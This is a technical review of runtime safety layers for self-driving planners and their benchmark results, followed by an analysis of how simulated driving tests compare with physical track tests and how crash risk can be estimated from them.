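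### How AutoAgent0 works

The most complete recent experiment of this kind is *AutoAgent0*, from October 2026. Its enforcer has three parts: a verifier that scores planned paths, a scene check that corrects the list of nearby objects, and a recovery planner used when the verifier rejects every path the driving model proposes.

The verifier gives each path a score:

score = N · D · V · (5T + 5P + 2L) / 12

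- N is 0 if the path leads to a predicted collision within 1.5 seconds (3 seconds for pedestrians, and longer if the car needs longer to stop). Otherwise it is 1.
- D is 1 if the path ends in a driving or parking lane, 0.5 on the hard shoulder and 0 off the road.
- V is 0 if the time to collision with a pedestrian is too short, and T is 0 if it is too short with anyone. Otherwise they are 1.
- P is the progress along the route compared with driving at 5 m/s, up to a maximum of 1.
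- L is 1 if the path ends within 1.5 metres of a lane's centre, and otherwise 0.

To pass, a path must score at least 0.43 and meet some checks on its direction. A plan to wait behind an obstacle gets no points for progress but still scores 7/12, or 0.58, so the car is allowed to stop. A path that comes too close in time to another vehicle can also pass if it makes enough progress. With L at 1, its progress score P must be at least 0.63, or about 3.2 m/s. The verifier would reject such a path at 2 m/s but could accept it at 5 m/s, which is odd for a safety check. The collision test N still applies, however.

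The scene check gets its objects from a separate detector, taken from BridgeDrive, and compares them with the lidar data. If the detector reports an object that the lidar data doesn't support, or misses a cluster of lidar points, a vision-language model can use the camera image to determine whether to keep the object.

The recovery planner has a library of 15 manoeuvres, including waiting, creeping forward, reversing, passing an obstacle in the next lane and a three-point turn. A vision-language model, Claude Opus 5 in most of the tests, picks a manoeuvre. Ordinary code then tries different speeds and distances and sends the resulting paths to the verifier. If the verifier rejects them all, the language model receives the reasons and chooses again, up to a limit. If no path has passed by then, the car brakes.

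### Results on Fail2Drive and NavSafe-∞

The team attached AutoAgent0 to three frozen models and ran each model three times on Fail2Drive's 100 pairs of standard and changed routes. The table shows success rates.

| Driving model | Standard routes, alone | Standard routes, with AutoAgent0 | Changed routes, alone | Changed routes, with AutoAgent0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 36.3% | 69.0% | 27.6% | 69.0% |
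| SparseDriveV2 | 74.0% | 85.7% | 52.7% | 81.0% |
| BridgeDrive | 95.0% | 95.3% | 75.0% | 85.3% |

AutoAgent0 helped most where the model was weak or the situation unfamiliar. For SparseDriveV2, the biggest gain was 40 percentage points, in the behavioural scenarios, such as a completely blocked road. In the scenarios that require steering round an unfamiliar obstacle, the car got stuck in many of the runs where it avoided a collision, because no manoeuvre fitted the space.

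Some of the improvement comes from better sensing. UniAD and SparseDriveV2 drive with cameras only, and AutoAgent0 adds lidar, radar and BridgeDrive's detector. Averaged over both kinds of route, SparseDriveV2 with AutoAgent0 succeeded on 83.4%, slightly less than BridgeDrive alone (85.0%), so someone who has BridgeDrive's detector could use BridgeDrive instead. The last row of the table is the most convincing, because BridgeDrive already had that detector and those types of sensor and still gained ten points on the changed routes.

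On NavSafe-∞, success rose from 27.7% to 60.5% for a planner called LTF, from 21.0% to 52.3% for DiffusionDrive, and from 48.8% to 63.6% for SparseDriveV2. Comfort scores fell by 17 to 25 points.

### What each part contributes

To separate the effects of the three parts, the team added them to SparseDriveV2 one at a time and tested each version on the Fail2Drive routes. Until they added the recovery planner, the car braked when no path passed the checks.

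| Set-up | Driving score | Success rate | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 alone | 66.5 | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With the verifier | 69.1 | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With the verifier and scene check | 76.0 | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With all three parts | 80.0 | 83.4% | 0.145 |
| With all three parts and perfect scene data | 81.4 | 90.3% | 0.110 |

The verifier alone prevented about 70 collisions per 200 routes, but the car succeeded on about seven fewer routes. In most cases, the car avoided a crash but failed the route in another way, such as by standing still until time ran out.

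The scene check increased successes and reduced collisions, because a more accurate list of objects prevents both needless braking and collisions. The recovery planner then added about 19 successes and 19 collisions per 200 routes. The count doesn't include how severe the collisions were, so it is hard to say whether the planner is an improvement overall. It probably is for a test route in CARLA, but for a car with passengers, an engineer would want to examine those 19 collisions first.

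The recovery planner also reduced the enforcer's interventions from 54 to 20 per kilometre. That is still one every 50 metres. Nearly all of the routes contain something difficult.

Extra manoeuvres help only if they are chosen well. When the team picked them at random, the success rate was 73%, slightly below the 74% with braking alone, and collisions rose to 0.210 per route. When the language model chose them, the success rate rose to 77%. Most of the remaining gain came from telling the model why the verifier had rejected its earlier choices.

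Giving the enforcer perfect scene data from the simulator raised the success rate from 83.4% to 90.3%, so perception errors seem to account for roughly two-fifths of the failures that occurred without it. The rest occurred even when the enforcer had the correct position of every object.

Adjusting the verifier's threshold shows the same conflict between safety and progress. On a subset of 34 routes, the results were:

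| Threshold | Collisions per route | Routes that ran out of time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.176 | 4 | 70.6% |
| 0.43 | 0.059 | 2 | 88.2% |
| 0.60 | 0.029 | 8 | 76.5% |
| 0.84 | 0.000 | 12 | 64.7% |

The strictest setting prevented every collision but left the car stranded on a third of the routes. The best threshold is less certain than it appears in the table. The car had four collisions at 0.40 and five at 0.45, instead of two. There is no obvious reason why both thresholds should be worse, so the differences may be noise.

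### AutoAgent0 against other enforcers

The team also compared seven enforcers on 160 of the Fail2Drive routes, running each enforcer once per route with the same seed. All seven used the same detector and were wrapped around the same frozen SparseDriveV2.

| Enforcer | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7 | 63.8% |
| RSS | 69.5 | 55.6% |
| Predictive control of speed | 67.7 | 48.8% |
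| Predictive control of speed and steering | 62.7 | 56.3% |
| Uncertainty monitor | 67.6 | 46.3% |
| AESOP, adapted | 51.0 | 48.8% |
| AESOP with AutoAgent0's manoeuvres | 62.6 | 61.3% |
| AutoAgent0 | 80.7 | 83.8% |

Predictive control plans a few seconds ahead and chooses the controls that best meet its goals and limits. The uncertainty monitor slows the car when SparseDriveV2 scores none of its possible paths clearly above the rest. When the scene looks abnormal, AESOP, a 2024 method, uses a language model to choose between driving on and stopping in a particular area.

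RSS raised the driving score but cut the number of successful routes from 102 to 89. This is possible because a car that brakes in time and then gets stuck keeps most of its points but fails the route. RSS apparently prevented some collisions that would have lost many points, but also stopped the car on routes it would otherwise have finished. The drop of 13 routes could be luck, since two separate sets of 160 runs would differ by that much about one time in seven. AutoAgent0's gain of 32 routes is far too large to be luck.

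All six alternatives lowered the success rate, but *AutoAgent0* doesn't test them quite as their designers intended. The team made its own adaptations for CARLA, and an alternative's plan replaced the original only if AutoAgent0's verifier scored it higher. A plan to brake earns few points for progress, so it scores lower than any moving plan that the verifier rates as safe. In one scene with animals crossing the road, RSS produced a plan to brake, but the original plan scored higher, and the car drove on and hit them. A version with compulsory braking, as in the original RSS model, might have had fewer collisions. But it would probably have got stuck more often, so its success rate would probably still have been lower than AutoAgent0's.

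AESOP also worked under a stricter time limit. The simulation kept running while AESOP's small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, generated an answer, and the car braked if the answer took more than one simulated second. The simulation paused while AutoAgent0's recovery planner ran. The choice of language model explains little of the gap, because AutoAgent0 still reached 80.5% on all 200 routes with Qwen3.5-9B.

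### Extra detectors and a paused clock

For the Fail2Drive tests, the team added two detectors to BridgeDrive's own, one for pedestrians, trained on 1,831 CARLA frames, and one for stationary obstacles, trained on 2,520. The labels came from the simulator. The appendix describes the frames only as CARLA sensor data, so they may have included Fail2Drive's unusual animals and obstacles, which are supposed to be unfamiliar. All the enforcers in the comparison used the same detectors, so the extra detectors don't explain AutoAgent0's lead over RSS, but they could explain part of its lead over SparseDriveV2 alone. The experiments don't measure how large that part is. The NavSafe-∞ results are reassuring because success rose by 15 to 33 points without the extra detectors.

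The delays are a bigger obstacle to using AutoAgent0 in a car. In the closed-loop tests, a recovery request to Claude Opus 5 typically took 4.2 seconds, long enough for a car at 20 km/h to cover 23 metres. The simulator paused during these requests, so the results don't reflect the delay. Even without the language model, SparseDriveV2 and its adapter typically took about 0.4 seconds to produce each plan on the shared test computers, while the simulation required one every 0.05 seconds.

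### GuardAD and the second question

*GuardAD* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) presents a safeguard for driving models that are language models with camera input. It turns the scene into simple statements, such as "a bicycle is approaching from the front", and uses weighted rules to combine them over the last four time steps into constraints on what the car may do. If the model's chosen action violates a constraint, GuardAD adds that constraint to the prompt (for example, that only slowing down or stopping is allowed at a red light) and runs the model again. This is less strict than replacing the command, since it relies on the model to choose a better action the second time.

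In CARLA, GuardAD raised the route success rate of the DriveLM model from 8.46% to 12.32%. This is a relative gain of 46%, but the car still failed on about seven of every eight routes with GuardAD running.

A separate test used videos of real accidents involving pedestrians and cyclists. DriveLM proposed actions, and GPT-4o assessed whether they would lead to an accident and how good the answers were. The accident rate fell from 64% to 36% with GuardAD, and the quality score rose from 42 to 52. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the second question with a forced cautious action, such as stopping, the accident rate fell further, to 29%, but the quality score dropped to 38. No car drove in this test, so the accident rates are based on GPT-4o's predictions.

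The team also had an experienced driver operate a real vehicle connected to a CARLA scene in which a pedestrian rushes into the road. They recorded 20 trials and gave the recordings to DriveLM. The collision rates were 35% for the driver, 65% for DriveLM and 40% for DriveLM with GuardAD. The two DriveLM rates come from an open-loop test, which counted a collision as avoided if DriveLM or GuardAD output a stop decision at any point in the 2.5 seconds before impact. A stop decision 0.1 seconds before impact would count, even though no car could brake in time, and a model that always output "stop" would get a perfect result. GuardAD also lengthened each decision from 1.36 to 1.77 seconds, and a decision that long would take up most of the 2.5 seconds.

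### A guarded planner in the AlpaSim challenge

Runs repeat much more exactly in AlpaSim than in CARLA, which makes paired comparisons easier. *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer* (Shu, Hong and Guo, 2026) describes the system that won one track of the 2026 AlpaSim challenge. When the team reran 1,198 scenes, every result was the same.

The GuardLTF system wraps a frozen copy of LTF, the camera-only planner also used in the NavSafe-∞ tests. Each scene lasts 5 seconds and scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays more than 4 metres from the human driver's path. Otherwise, the score depends on how far the car gets compared with that driver.

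The simplest safeguards hold a stationary car until the vehicle ahead has moved off, stop the car behind obstacles and keep its path on the road the planner has detected. The team then added a second path decoder, a copy of the part of the network that outputs the path, retrained with a penalty for coming within 15 centimetres of the road's edge. Finally, they added rules for setting off again. They tested each stage on the same 3,625 scenes.

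| Set-up | Scenes with a collision or road exit | Collisions among these | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTF alone | 103 | 11 | 0.936 |
| With basic safeguards | 90 | 10 | 0.924 |
| With the second decoder | 57 | 7 | 0.933 |
| With rules for following and setting off | 58 | 7 | 0.953 |
| Full system, with an improved decoder | 45 | 7 | 0.957 |

The basic safeguards prevented 13 failures, which can add at most 0.004 to the mean score. The score fell by 0.012, so lack of progress by held cars must have lowered it by about 0.016. Adding the rules for setting off recovered this loss without causing more failures. One of these rules lets a stationary car creep forward by up to 3.5 metres if a separate detector reports at least 8 metres of free road.

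The 95% confidence interval for the full system's gain in mean score is 0.010 to 0.028, so the improvement is real on these scenes. But most of the reduction in failures came from retraining the decoder, which is closer to improving the driving model than to enforcing a rule. Collisions fell only from 11 to 7. Shu and colleagues also used these scenes to choose some of the components, which tends to inflate the measured gain.

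The challenge's hidden test set of 1,000 scenes avoids that problem. The full system scored 0.976 and drove 2.28 kilometres per incident, compared with 0.921 and 0.83 kilometres for LTF alone. The basic safeguards also raised the score on this set, to 0.971, so how much they reduce progress depends on the scenes. The winning entry, a lighter version, scored 0.969. It won on a separate ranking score, on which the team's four versions were within 38 points of each other and each had an uncertainty range about 300 points wide.

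### Stopping safely and finishing safely

In all of these experiments, making the car stop more often prevented collisions, but in most of them it also left the car short of its destination. To finish safely, the car also needed either better information about the scene or a safe way to start moving again. AutoAgent0's new manoeuvres brought collisions back, while GuardLTF's creeping rule added no failures, probably because the car only moves onto road that the detector has checked.

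Stopping isn't always safe either. Under GuardLTF's earlier rules, the vehicle behind hit the stopped car in 76 scenes, and letting the car creep forward reduced this to 39. A real driver would have avoided many of these collisions by braking, but AlpaSim's replayed traffic can't brake. None of the collisions counted against GuardLTF, because the car behind was at fault.

Protected cars can also block each other. In the CoSafe experiments, Wang and colleagues ran two to eight cars with the same driving model on 46 routes. When that model was VAD, Argus cut collisions from 133 to 26, but deadlocks rose from 1 to 16 because each car gave way to the others. CoSafe has a roadside computer decide which car goes first, and it reduced collisions to 6, with 5 deadlocks. It requires roadside equipment and a radio link to every car.

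The driving score can penalise a system for stopping, even when stopping is the right way to end a test. Bulat and colleagues varied the gap between two parked cars from 3.64 metres to zero. At the four widths that were too narrow, SimLingo drove on and hit the parked cars in all 12 runs, with an average driving score of 52. The systems that stopped every time averaged between 38 and 41. BridgeDrive also drove on every time but averaged only 36, so driving on doesn't always earn a higher score. An enforcer that correctly made SimLingo stop could therefore lower its score.

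Bulat and colleagues propose a measure called decision accuracy, which averages how often the car passes cleanly when it can get through and how often it stops when it can't. A car that always stops scores 0.5, and so does one that always drives on, provided it passes cleanly wherever there is room. Testers could use the same mix of open and blocked roads to evaluate an enforcer, so that stopping the car every time gives no advantage.

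## Checking simulated results against physical tests

An enforcer that prevents collisions in CARLA may do better or worse on a real street. How much its performance changes depends on the reality gap, the difference between what happens in simulation and in the corresponding physical test.

The gap can mislead a tester in two ways. If the simulated car stops for the pedestrian but the real car would hit them, the tester gets false confidence. If the simulated car hits the pedestrian but the real car would stop in time, the tester gets a false alarm, which wastes engineers' time. False confidence is usually worse, because someone may get hurt. A stricter pass mark makes false confidence less likely but false alarms more likely. For example, the tester could require the simulated car to stop 1.5 metres from the pedestrian when 1 metre would be enough on the road.

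### Where the gap arises

In their mapping study of October 2026, Lambertenghi and colleagues divide a test set-up into six components, each of which can be real or simulated. If the ego vehicle is approaching a pedestrian at 20 km/h, each component could differ from reality:

- Scenario (the road and the weather): the real street slopes slightly downhill, so the car needs longer to stop.
- Other actors: the simulated pedestrian walks at a steady speed, while a real one hesitates.
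- Perception: the simulated camera image is cleaner than a real one, so the detector finds the pedestrian sooner.
- Localisation: the simulator gives the car its exact position, while satellite positioning may be off by a metre.
- Vehicle dynamics: the real brakes are weaker, or the tyres have less grip.
- Computing hardware: the computer in the car is slower than the one in the test lab.

Small errors in a simulation can change the test result. In the earlier pedestrian example, a delay of 0.1 seconds used up the car's margin of 40 centimetres. Brakes that slow the car at 4 m/s² instead of 5 would also use it up, because they add 77 centimetres to the stopping distance at 20 km/h.

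Errors can also cancel out at one speed but not at another, so a match at one speed is weak evidence of a match at another. Suppose the real car reacts 0.1 seconds later than the simulated one but brakes harder, at 5 m/s² instead of about 4.2. At 20 km/h both cars stop in about 3.6 metres, so the simulator looks accurate. At 50 km/h the simulated car needs about 2 metres more than the real one.

### What 235 studies measured

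For the mapping study, Lambertenghi and colleagues searched for peer-reviewed work published since 2018 and narrowed 4,195 publications to 235. Of these, 76% try to reduce the gap between simulation and reality, and the rest only measure it. Perception gets the most attention, with 84 studies devoted to it alone. No study focuses mainly on localisation, although seven include it among their more specific targets.

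The researchers sorted most of the measurements into four families: what the sensors detect, how the driving system behaves, how the vehicle moves, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies report measurements from more than one family, and only three cover all four. This makes many results hard to use, because a tester wants to know whether a difference in the images changes how the car drives, and whether that changes the test result. More realistic images may not change how the car brakes. A small timing error can turn a pass into a failure if the car stops close to the limit. Even a study that measures both images and collisions may not show that the images affected the collisions.

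Lambertenghi and colleagues say that anyone who claims simulated results match real ones should state which decision the results will support, which driving system and conditions the claim covers, what they compared the simulation with, and how close a match they require. They also ask for the full table of passes and failures, with routine cases separated from those near the pass mark. Few studies come close to this. Although 132 make some direct or matched comparison between simulation and reality, only eight report how often the car passed or failed, or how often a person had to take over. Outsiders can't easily work out the missing numbers, because 188 of the 235 studies released no code, data or other test material.

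### Four ways of testing a small car

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) measured the gap by giving a Donkey Car, a small open-source model vehicle, the same driving tasks in four types of test. The car had a camera and a depth sensor that reaches 5 metres.

- In the software-in-the-loop tests, the team simulated both the car and its surroundings.
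- In the vehicle-in-the-loop tests, the real car drove around the room, but the driving system received only simulated sensor data.
- In the mixed-reality tests, the real car used its real sensors, and the team inserted simulated obstacles into the data.
- In the physical tests, everything was real.

The team tested two driving systems. One was an end-to-end network that had learned from 50 laps of real driving and used only the camera. The other was a modular system that found obstacles by grouping nearby points from the depth sensor and then planned a path around them.

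On the easy course, the obstacles stood on straight sections. On the hard course, one stood on a bend and another just after it. The third course was in a different room, which was not in the network's training data. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left the track.

| System and course | Physical | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy | 0 of 5 failed | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
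| End-to-end, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 |

The pure simulation showed failures by the end-to-end system on the hard course that did not occur in the physical tests. It also missed failures that did occur, by the same system in the new room and by the modular system on the hard course. Mixed reality produced the same number of failures as the physical tests every time. The modular system also hit obstacles in the same place in both kinds of test, though it left the track at slightly different points.

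The false alarm is the best-supported of these differences. Five failures against none would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The probability is about 8% for the modular system, which failed in four of eight physical runs and never in simulation, and 10% for the new room.

### Why perception mattered more than actuation

The simulated car moved differently from the real one. In left turns, for example, its turning radius was 0.98 metres, against 1.79 metres for the real car. (The team also reports that the simulated car travelled 30% further in three-second trials at a 70% lower average speed, figures that are hard to reconcile.) But these errors in movement, which the team calls the actuation gap, don't seem to have caused the wrong verdicts.

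With its own obstacle detector, the modular system failed half of its physical runs on the hard course because it detected obstacles too late, a problem that the simulator's ideal sensor data had hidden. The best evidence comes from an extra test in which the team bypassed the detector and gave the planner the obstacles' true positions. All eight physical runs then succeeded, as did all eight simulated ones, although the real car still steered and braked differently from the simulated one. The typical distance between the simulated and real paths fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres.

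The end-to-end system failed all five runs on the hard course in vehicle-in-the-loop testing, even though using the real car removes most of the actuation gap. The failures disappeared when the team switched to mixed reality. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical to the real images, images with obstacles scored 0.21 in the simulator and 0.93 in mixed reality.

That improvement comes partly from how the mixed images were made, because only the obstacles were artificial and the rest was the real room. The obstacles were not always in the right place. With two obstacles 40 centimetres away, their outlines in the mixed and real images overlapped by 75%, but at 160 centimetres they overlapped by only 29%.

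The finding that perception matters more may not hold for a full-size car. The small car drove at less than 1 m/s on a flat indoor floor, where weak brakes or worn tyres hardly matter, but they could determine the outcome at 20 m/s on a wet road. The simulator's images were also not very realistic, and the network had learned only from real ones. This probably made the perception gap larger than it would be with a better simulator.

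The experiment also couldn't reveal some parts of the gap. Motion-capture cameras gave the modular system its position with an average error of less than a millimetre, so the tests couldn't show the effects of poor localisation. A workstation ran the driving software in all four types of test, which removed any effect of a slower computer in the car. The car was also the only moving object. *Mind the Gap!* (2021), an earlier comparison of simulated and physical tests, covered even less of the driving task, because its models only had to stay in their lane.

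### Replaying simulated results on a full-size track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) repeated simulated tests with a full-size Lincoln running Apollo 3.5. They built a virtual copy of a California test site in the LGSVL simulator. In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on.

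The team simulated 1,294 versions of this scenario and counted a run as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian. About 2% were unsafe. They picked seven versions to repeat on the track: two unsafe, three safe but with settings close to those of unsafe ones, and two comfortably safe. They drove 23 runs there, using a dummy on a moving platform as the pedestrian.

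| Simulated result | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (2 versions) | 5 runs | 3 runs |
| Safe (5 versions) | 1 run | 14 runs |

Of the runs expected to be unsafe, 62.5% were unsafe, and of those expected to be safe, 93.3% were safe. Because there were so few runs, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 24% to 91% for the first figure and 68% to almost 100% for the second. These intervals are still too narrow because they treat the runs as independent, when the eight runs expected to be unsafe came from only two versions of the scenario.

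Some of the disagreement came from the track tests. The platform couldn't start automatically at the right moment, so someone watched a countdown and started it by hand. In one version, the smallest distance between car and dummy ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs. The team therefore simulated four of the track runs again with their measured timings. The simulated paths still differed much more from the real ones than from each other. The simulated car turned more sharply, perhaps because the simulator didn't properly model a slight uphill slope.

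Fremont and colleagues also examined six runs in which the real car behaved unsafely. They attributed four to planning, because Apollo kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and going first, and one to a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path. In the sixth, Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second, crept forward and hit it. These findings don't contradict the small-car results, which are about why simulated and real tests disagreed, not why the real car failed.

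Later researchers can easily read too much into such figures. *COLA* (2023), a paper about delays in driving software, says that 62% of unsafe behaviour in simulation leads to real crashes, and concludes that its own results in CARLA transfer well to the road. But only one of the eight track runs behind that figure ended in a crash. The figure also covers only one car, one version of Apollo, one junction and one simulator, which was LGSVL rather than CARLA.

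In the closed-road tests of SCENGE's scenarios described earlier, Liu and colleagues repeated only dangerous scenarios. The tests could therefore reveal simulated failures that don't happen on a real car, but not real failures that the simulation missed. To find those, a team has to repeat some of the scenarios that the car passed in simulation.

Matching the conditions can be difficult when the test is dangerous. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compares a real car with a simulated one in manoeuvres such as the J-turn, in which a reversing car spins round and drives off forwards. The team used the simulation to choose the least risky place for each real attempt. The real car reached only 5.6 m/s, compared with 12.8 m/s in simulation, so the turning rates could be compared only after correcting for speed, though the shape of the manoeuvre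 could be compared directly. The team made two real runs, which is too few to estimate a transfer rate.

### When two simulators disagree

Comparing two simulators is much cheaper than hiring a track, and it can show that at least one is wrong. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) cites a study by Borg and colleagues in which two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, often gave different results for the same pedestrian detector. In an example from *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, a lane-keeping system drove a 70-metre road with three bends. The car stayed in its lane in the Udacity simulator but left it in two others, Donkey and BeamNG.

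*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) compared verdicts from detailed and simple simulators on 592 scenarios. It tested Autoware Mini, a complete driving system, in CARLA and in a simple simulator that supplied the true positions of obstacles. It tested FrenetiX, a path planner, in BeamNG and in CommonRoad, a lightweight 2D simulator. The verdicts agreed in 78.5% of the scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX.

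The simple simulators were less useful than these rates suggest. Most of the agreement was on passes, and a failure occurred in both simulators in only 1.7% of all scenarios. When they disagreed, the simple simulator had usually missed a failure. In one experiment, the team searched for dangerous cut-ins in front of Autoware Mini. Six searches in the simple simulator ran about 3,700 tests without finding a failure that also occurred in CARLA. Searches that used only CARLA found 129 failures each on average, in about half as many tests.

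To combine the advantages of both simulators, SimFusion predicts where they will agree, then runs those scenarios in the simple simulator and the others in the detailed one. It found 2.1 times as many failures as the detailed simulator alone in the same time. However, when the team reran a sample of scenarios that had passed in the simple simulator, 20% of the pedestrian scenarios and 16% of the FrenetiX scenarios failed in the detailed one.

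Another option is to keep only the failures that occur in several simulators. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, 47% of the failures found by searching in one simulator also occurred in the others. When the search used two simulators at once, 70% did. Keeping only shared failures probably removes many false alarms, but it could also remove real failures that only one simulator is good enough to show.

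Simulated tests that share a flaw can give the same wrong result. In the small-car experiments, the software-in-the-loop and vehicle-in-the-loop tests used the same simulated images and gave the same false alarm on the hard course.

### How companies choose their tests

The practitioners whom Song and colleagues interviewed for their July 2026 study judged a simulator by what they wanted to test. A simulator good enough for testing planning may be useless for testing perception, which they found especially hard to simulate because of lighting, shadows and reflections. Closed tracks added real sensors and a real vehicle, and public roads added situations nobody had thought to simulate. Teams went back to simulation when the software changed.

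One practitioner said that a model may behave differently after engineers convert and compress it to run on the car's smaller computer, a problem that lab tests can miss. Teams therefore test the converted model in simulation again. Another practitioner said that complete logs from test vehicles can be hard to get, especially when the vehicles are in another country, and without them a team may be unable to explain why a real run differed from a simulated one.

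None of the nine participants described a generally accepted way to decide when there is enough evidence. The study relies on what they said about their work, since the researchers didn't observe any tests.

### Building a verdict table

A team deciding how far to trust its simulator should first write down the claim it wants to support. Some claims need no physical tests. The Fail2Drive comparison by Gerstenecker and colleagues, for example, needs none because it is only about driving in CARLA.

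The claim in the following example does need physical tests. The numbers are invented. A team claims that its simulator correctly predicts whether a particular car running a particular software version will stop at least 1 metre from a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van. The claim covers dry roads, daylight and speeds of up to 30 km/h. The team has simulated 1,000 versions of this scenario. The car passed 900 and failed 100.

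Next, the team chooses which versions to repeat on a track. Picking 60 at random would give only about six simulated failures, so the team picks 30 at random from the failures and 30 from the passes. If the track equipment can't reproduce some versions, the team should exclude them before choosing and limit its claim to the rest. Fremont and colleagues left out one group of unsafe versions because it was hard to stage with their equipment.

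The simulated and physical tests need the same software, speeds, starting positions, pass mark and rule for mixed results. The team runs each version three times in the simulator and three times on the track, and records a failure in either setting if any of the three runs there fails. Running a version more often in one setting would give it more chances to fail there. The plan requires 180 track runs. Fremont and colleagues needed about eight people and a full day to set up and complete around 25, so at that pace the tests would take more than a week.

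The invented results are:

| Simulated verdict | Failed on the track | Passed on the track | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 21 | 9 | 30 |
| Passed | 3 | 27 | 30 |

The simulated and physical verdicts agree for 48 of the 60 versions, or 80%. But 30% of the versions that failed in simulation passed the physical test (false alarms), and 10% of those that passed in simulation failed it (false confidence). The team should report these two rates separately, because the two kinds of error have different consequences.

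The 80% also doesn't apply to the full set of 1,000, in which passes are much more common. If the rates hold there, the real car would fail about 70 of the 100 versions that failed in simulation and about 90 of the 900 that passed. The simulator would then be right about 88% of the time, compared with 84% for predicting a pass every time. More than half of the real failures would be among the versions that passed in simulation.

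The estimate of 90 hidden failures is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for three failures out of 30 is about 2% to 27%, or roughly 20 to 240 hidden failures among the 900 simulated passes. If false confidence is the main worry, the team should spend its next track days testing more of those passes.

The team should also look at each disagreement between the simulator and the track tests. If the simulated car stopped less than 1.3 metres from the pedestrian in all three hidden failures, the team could raise the simulator's pass mark to 1.3 metres. It would then have to check the new mark with new track tests, because it chose the mark to fit these results.

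To find out why the tests disagree, the team can rerun the simulation with the speed and timing measured on the track. If the verdicts now match, the difference probably came from how the team staged the physical test. If they still differ, the team can give the planner the pedestrian's true position in both tests, as Lambertenghi and colleagues did with the small car's obstacles. If this removes the difference, it suggests that perception was the cause. Otherwise, the cause is more likely to be the brakes, the computer or another part of the set-up.

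The published result should include the four counts, how the team chose the versions to test, the conditions covered, and the software and simulator versions. After a change, the team may have to repeat only some of the tests. New tyres, for example, require new braking tests but probably don't affect whether the car detects the pedestrian. Retraining the detector does affect detection, so the team would need to repeat the crossing tests.

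## Estimating real-world risk from simulated tests

If the track tests went well, a team that trusts its simulator's results can report how often the car passes its scenarios. Most people want to know how often the car will crash, which also depends on how often it meets each situation on the road.

### What a thousand passes prove

Say the car stops for the pedestrian in all of 1,000 runs, with the walking speed and starting distance drawn at random from fixed ranges. Setting the chance of 1,000 passes, (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, to 5% gives the highest failure rate p that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

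(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

If a team runs 1,000 simulated tests without a failure, it can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. A single failure in those runs would raise that limit to about 0.47%. For other large numbers of runs without a failure, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs.

The runs have to be independent. Repeating ten versions of the crossing 100 times each also makes 1,000 runs, but it reveals little about an eleventh version. The 0.3% limit also applies only to scenarios drawn in the same way, so it doesn't cover running children if the ranges left them out.

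Even if the 0.3% limit is valid, it is a collision rate per pedestrian who steps out, so the rate per kilometre depends on how often the car meets one. The limit corresponds to about one collision per 330,000 km if that happens every 1,000 km, and about one per 33 million km if it happens every 100,000 km.

Driving on real roads avoids this problem, because situations occur there at their natural frequency. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applies the same formula to miles instead of scenarios. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, they would have to drive 275 million miles (about 440 million km) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

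That is the best case, since one death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring a fatality rate of this size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Testing for less severe events takes far less driving. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that autonomous vehicles match them.

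Ladkin (2025) points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, that the idea had two predecessors in aerospace, almost 25 years older, which the report doesn't mention. The calculation assumes that the car stays the same throughout, but developers change their software all the time.

Simulating the 275 million miles instead would take 11 million hours of driving at 25 mph. A thousand computers running in real time would need about 15 months, and CARLA often runs more slowly than that. The simulated traffic would also have to produce dangerous situations as often as real traffic does.

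### Weighting scenarios by how often they happen

A cheaper approach is to test each type of situation separately and weight the results by exposure, meaning how often the car meets that type on the road. Here is an invented example with two types:

| Situation | How often the car meets it | Share ending in a collision | Collisions per 100,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | Once per 1,000 km | 2% | 2.0 |
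| A pedestrian darts out | Once per 100,000 km | 20% | 0.2 |
| Total | | | 2.2 |

The unweighted average of the two collision rates is 11%, but this does not measure risk on the road because it leaves out how often each scenario occurs. If cut-ins became ten times as common, the average would still be 11%, even though the car would have more than 20 collisions per 100,000 km.

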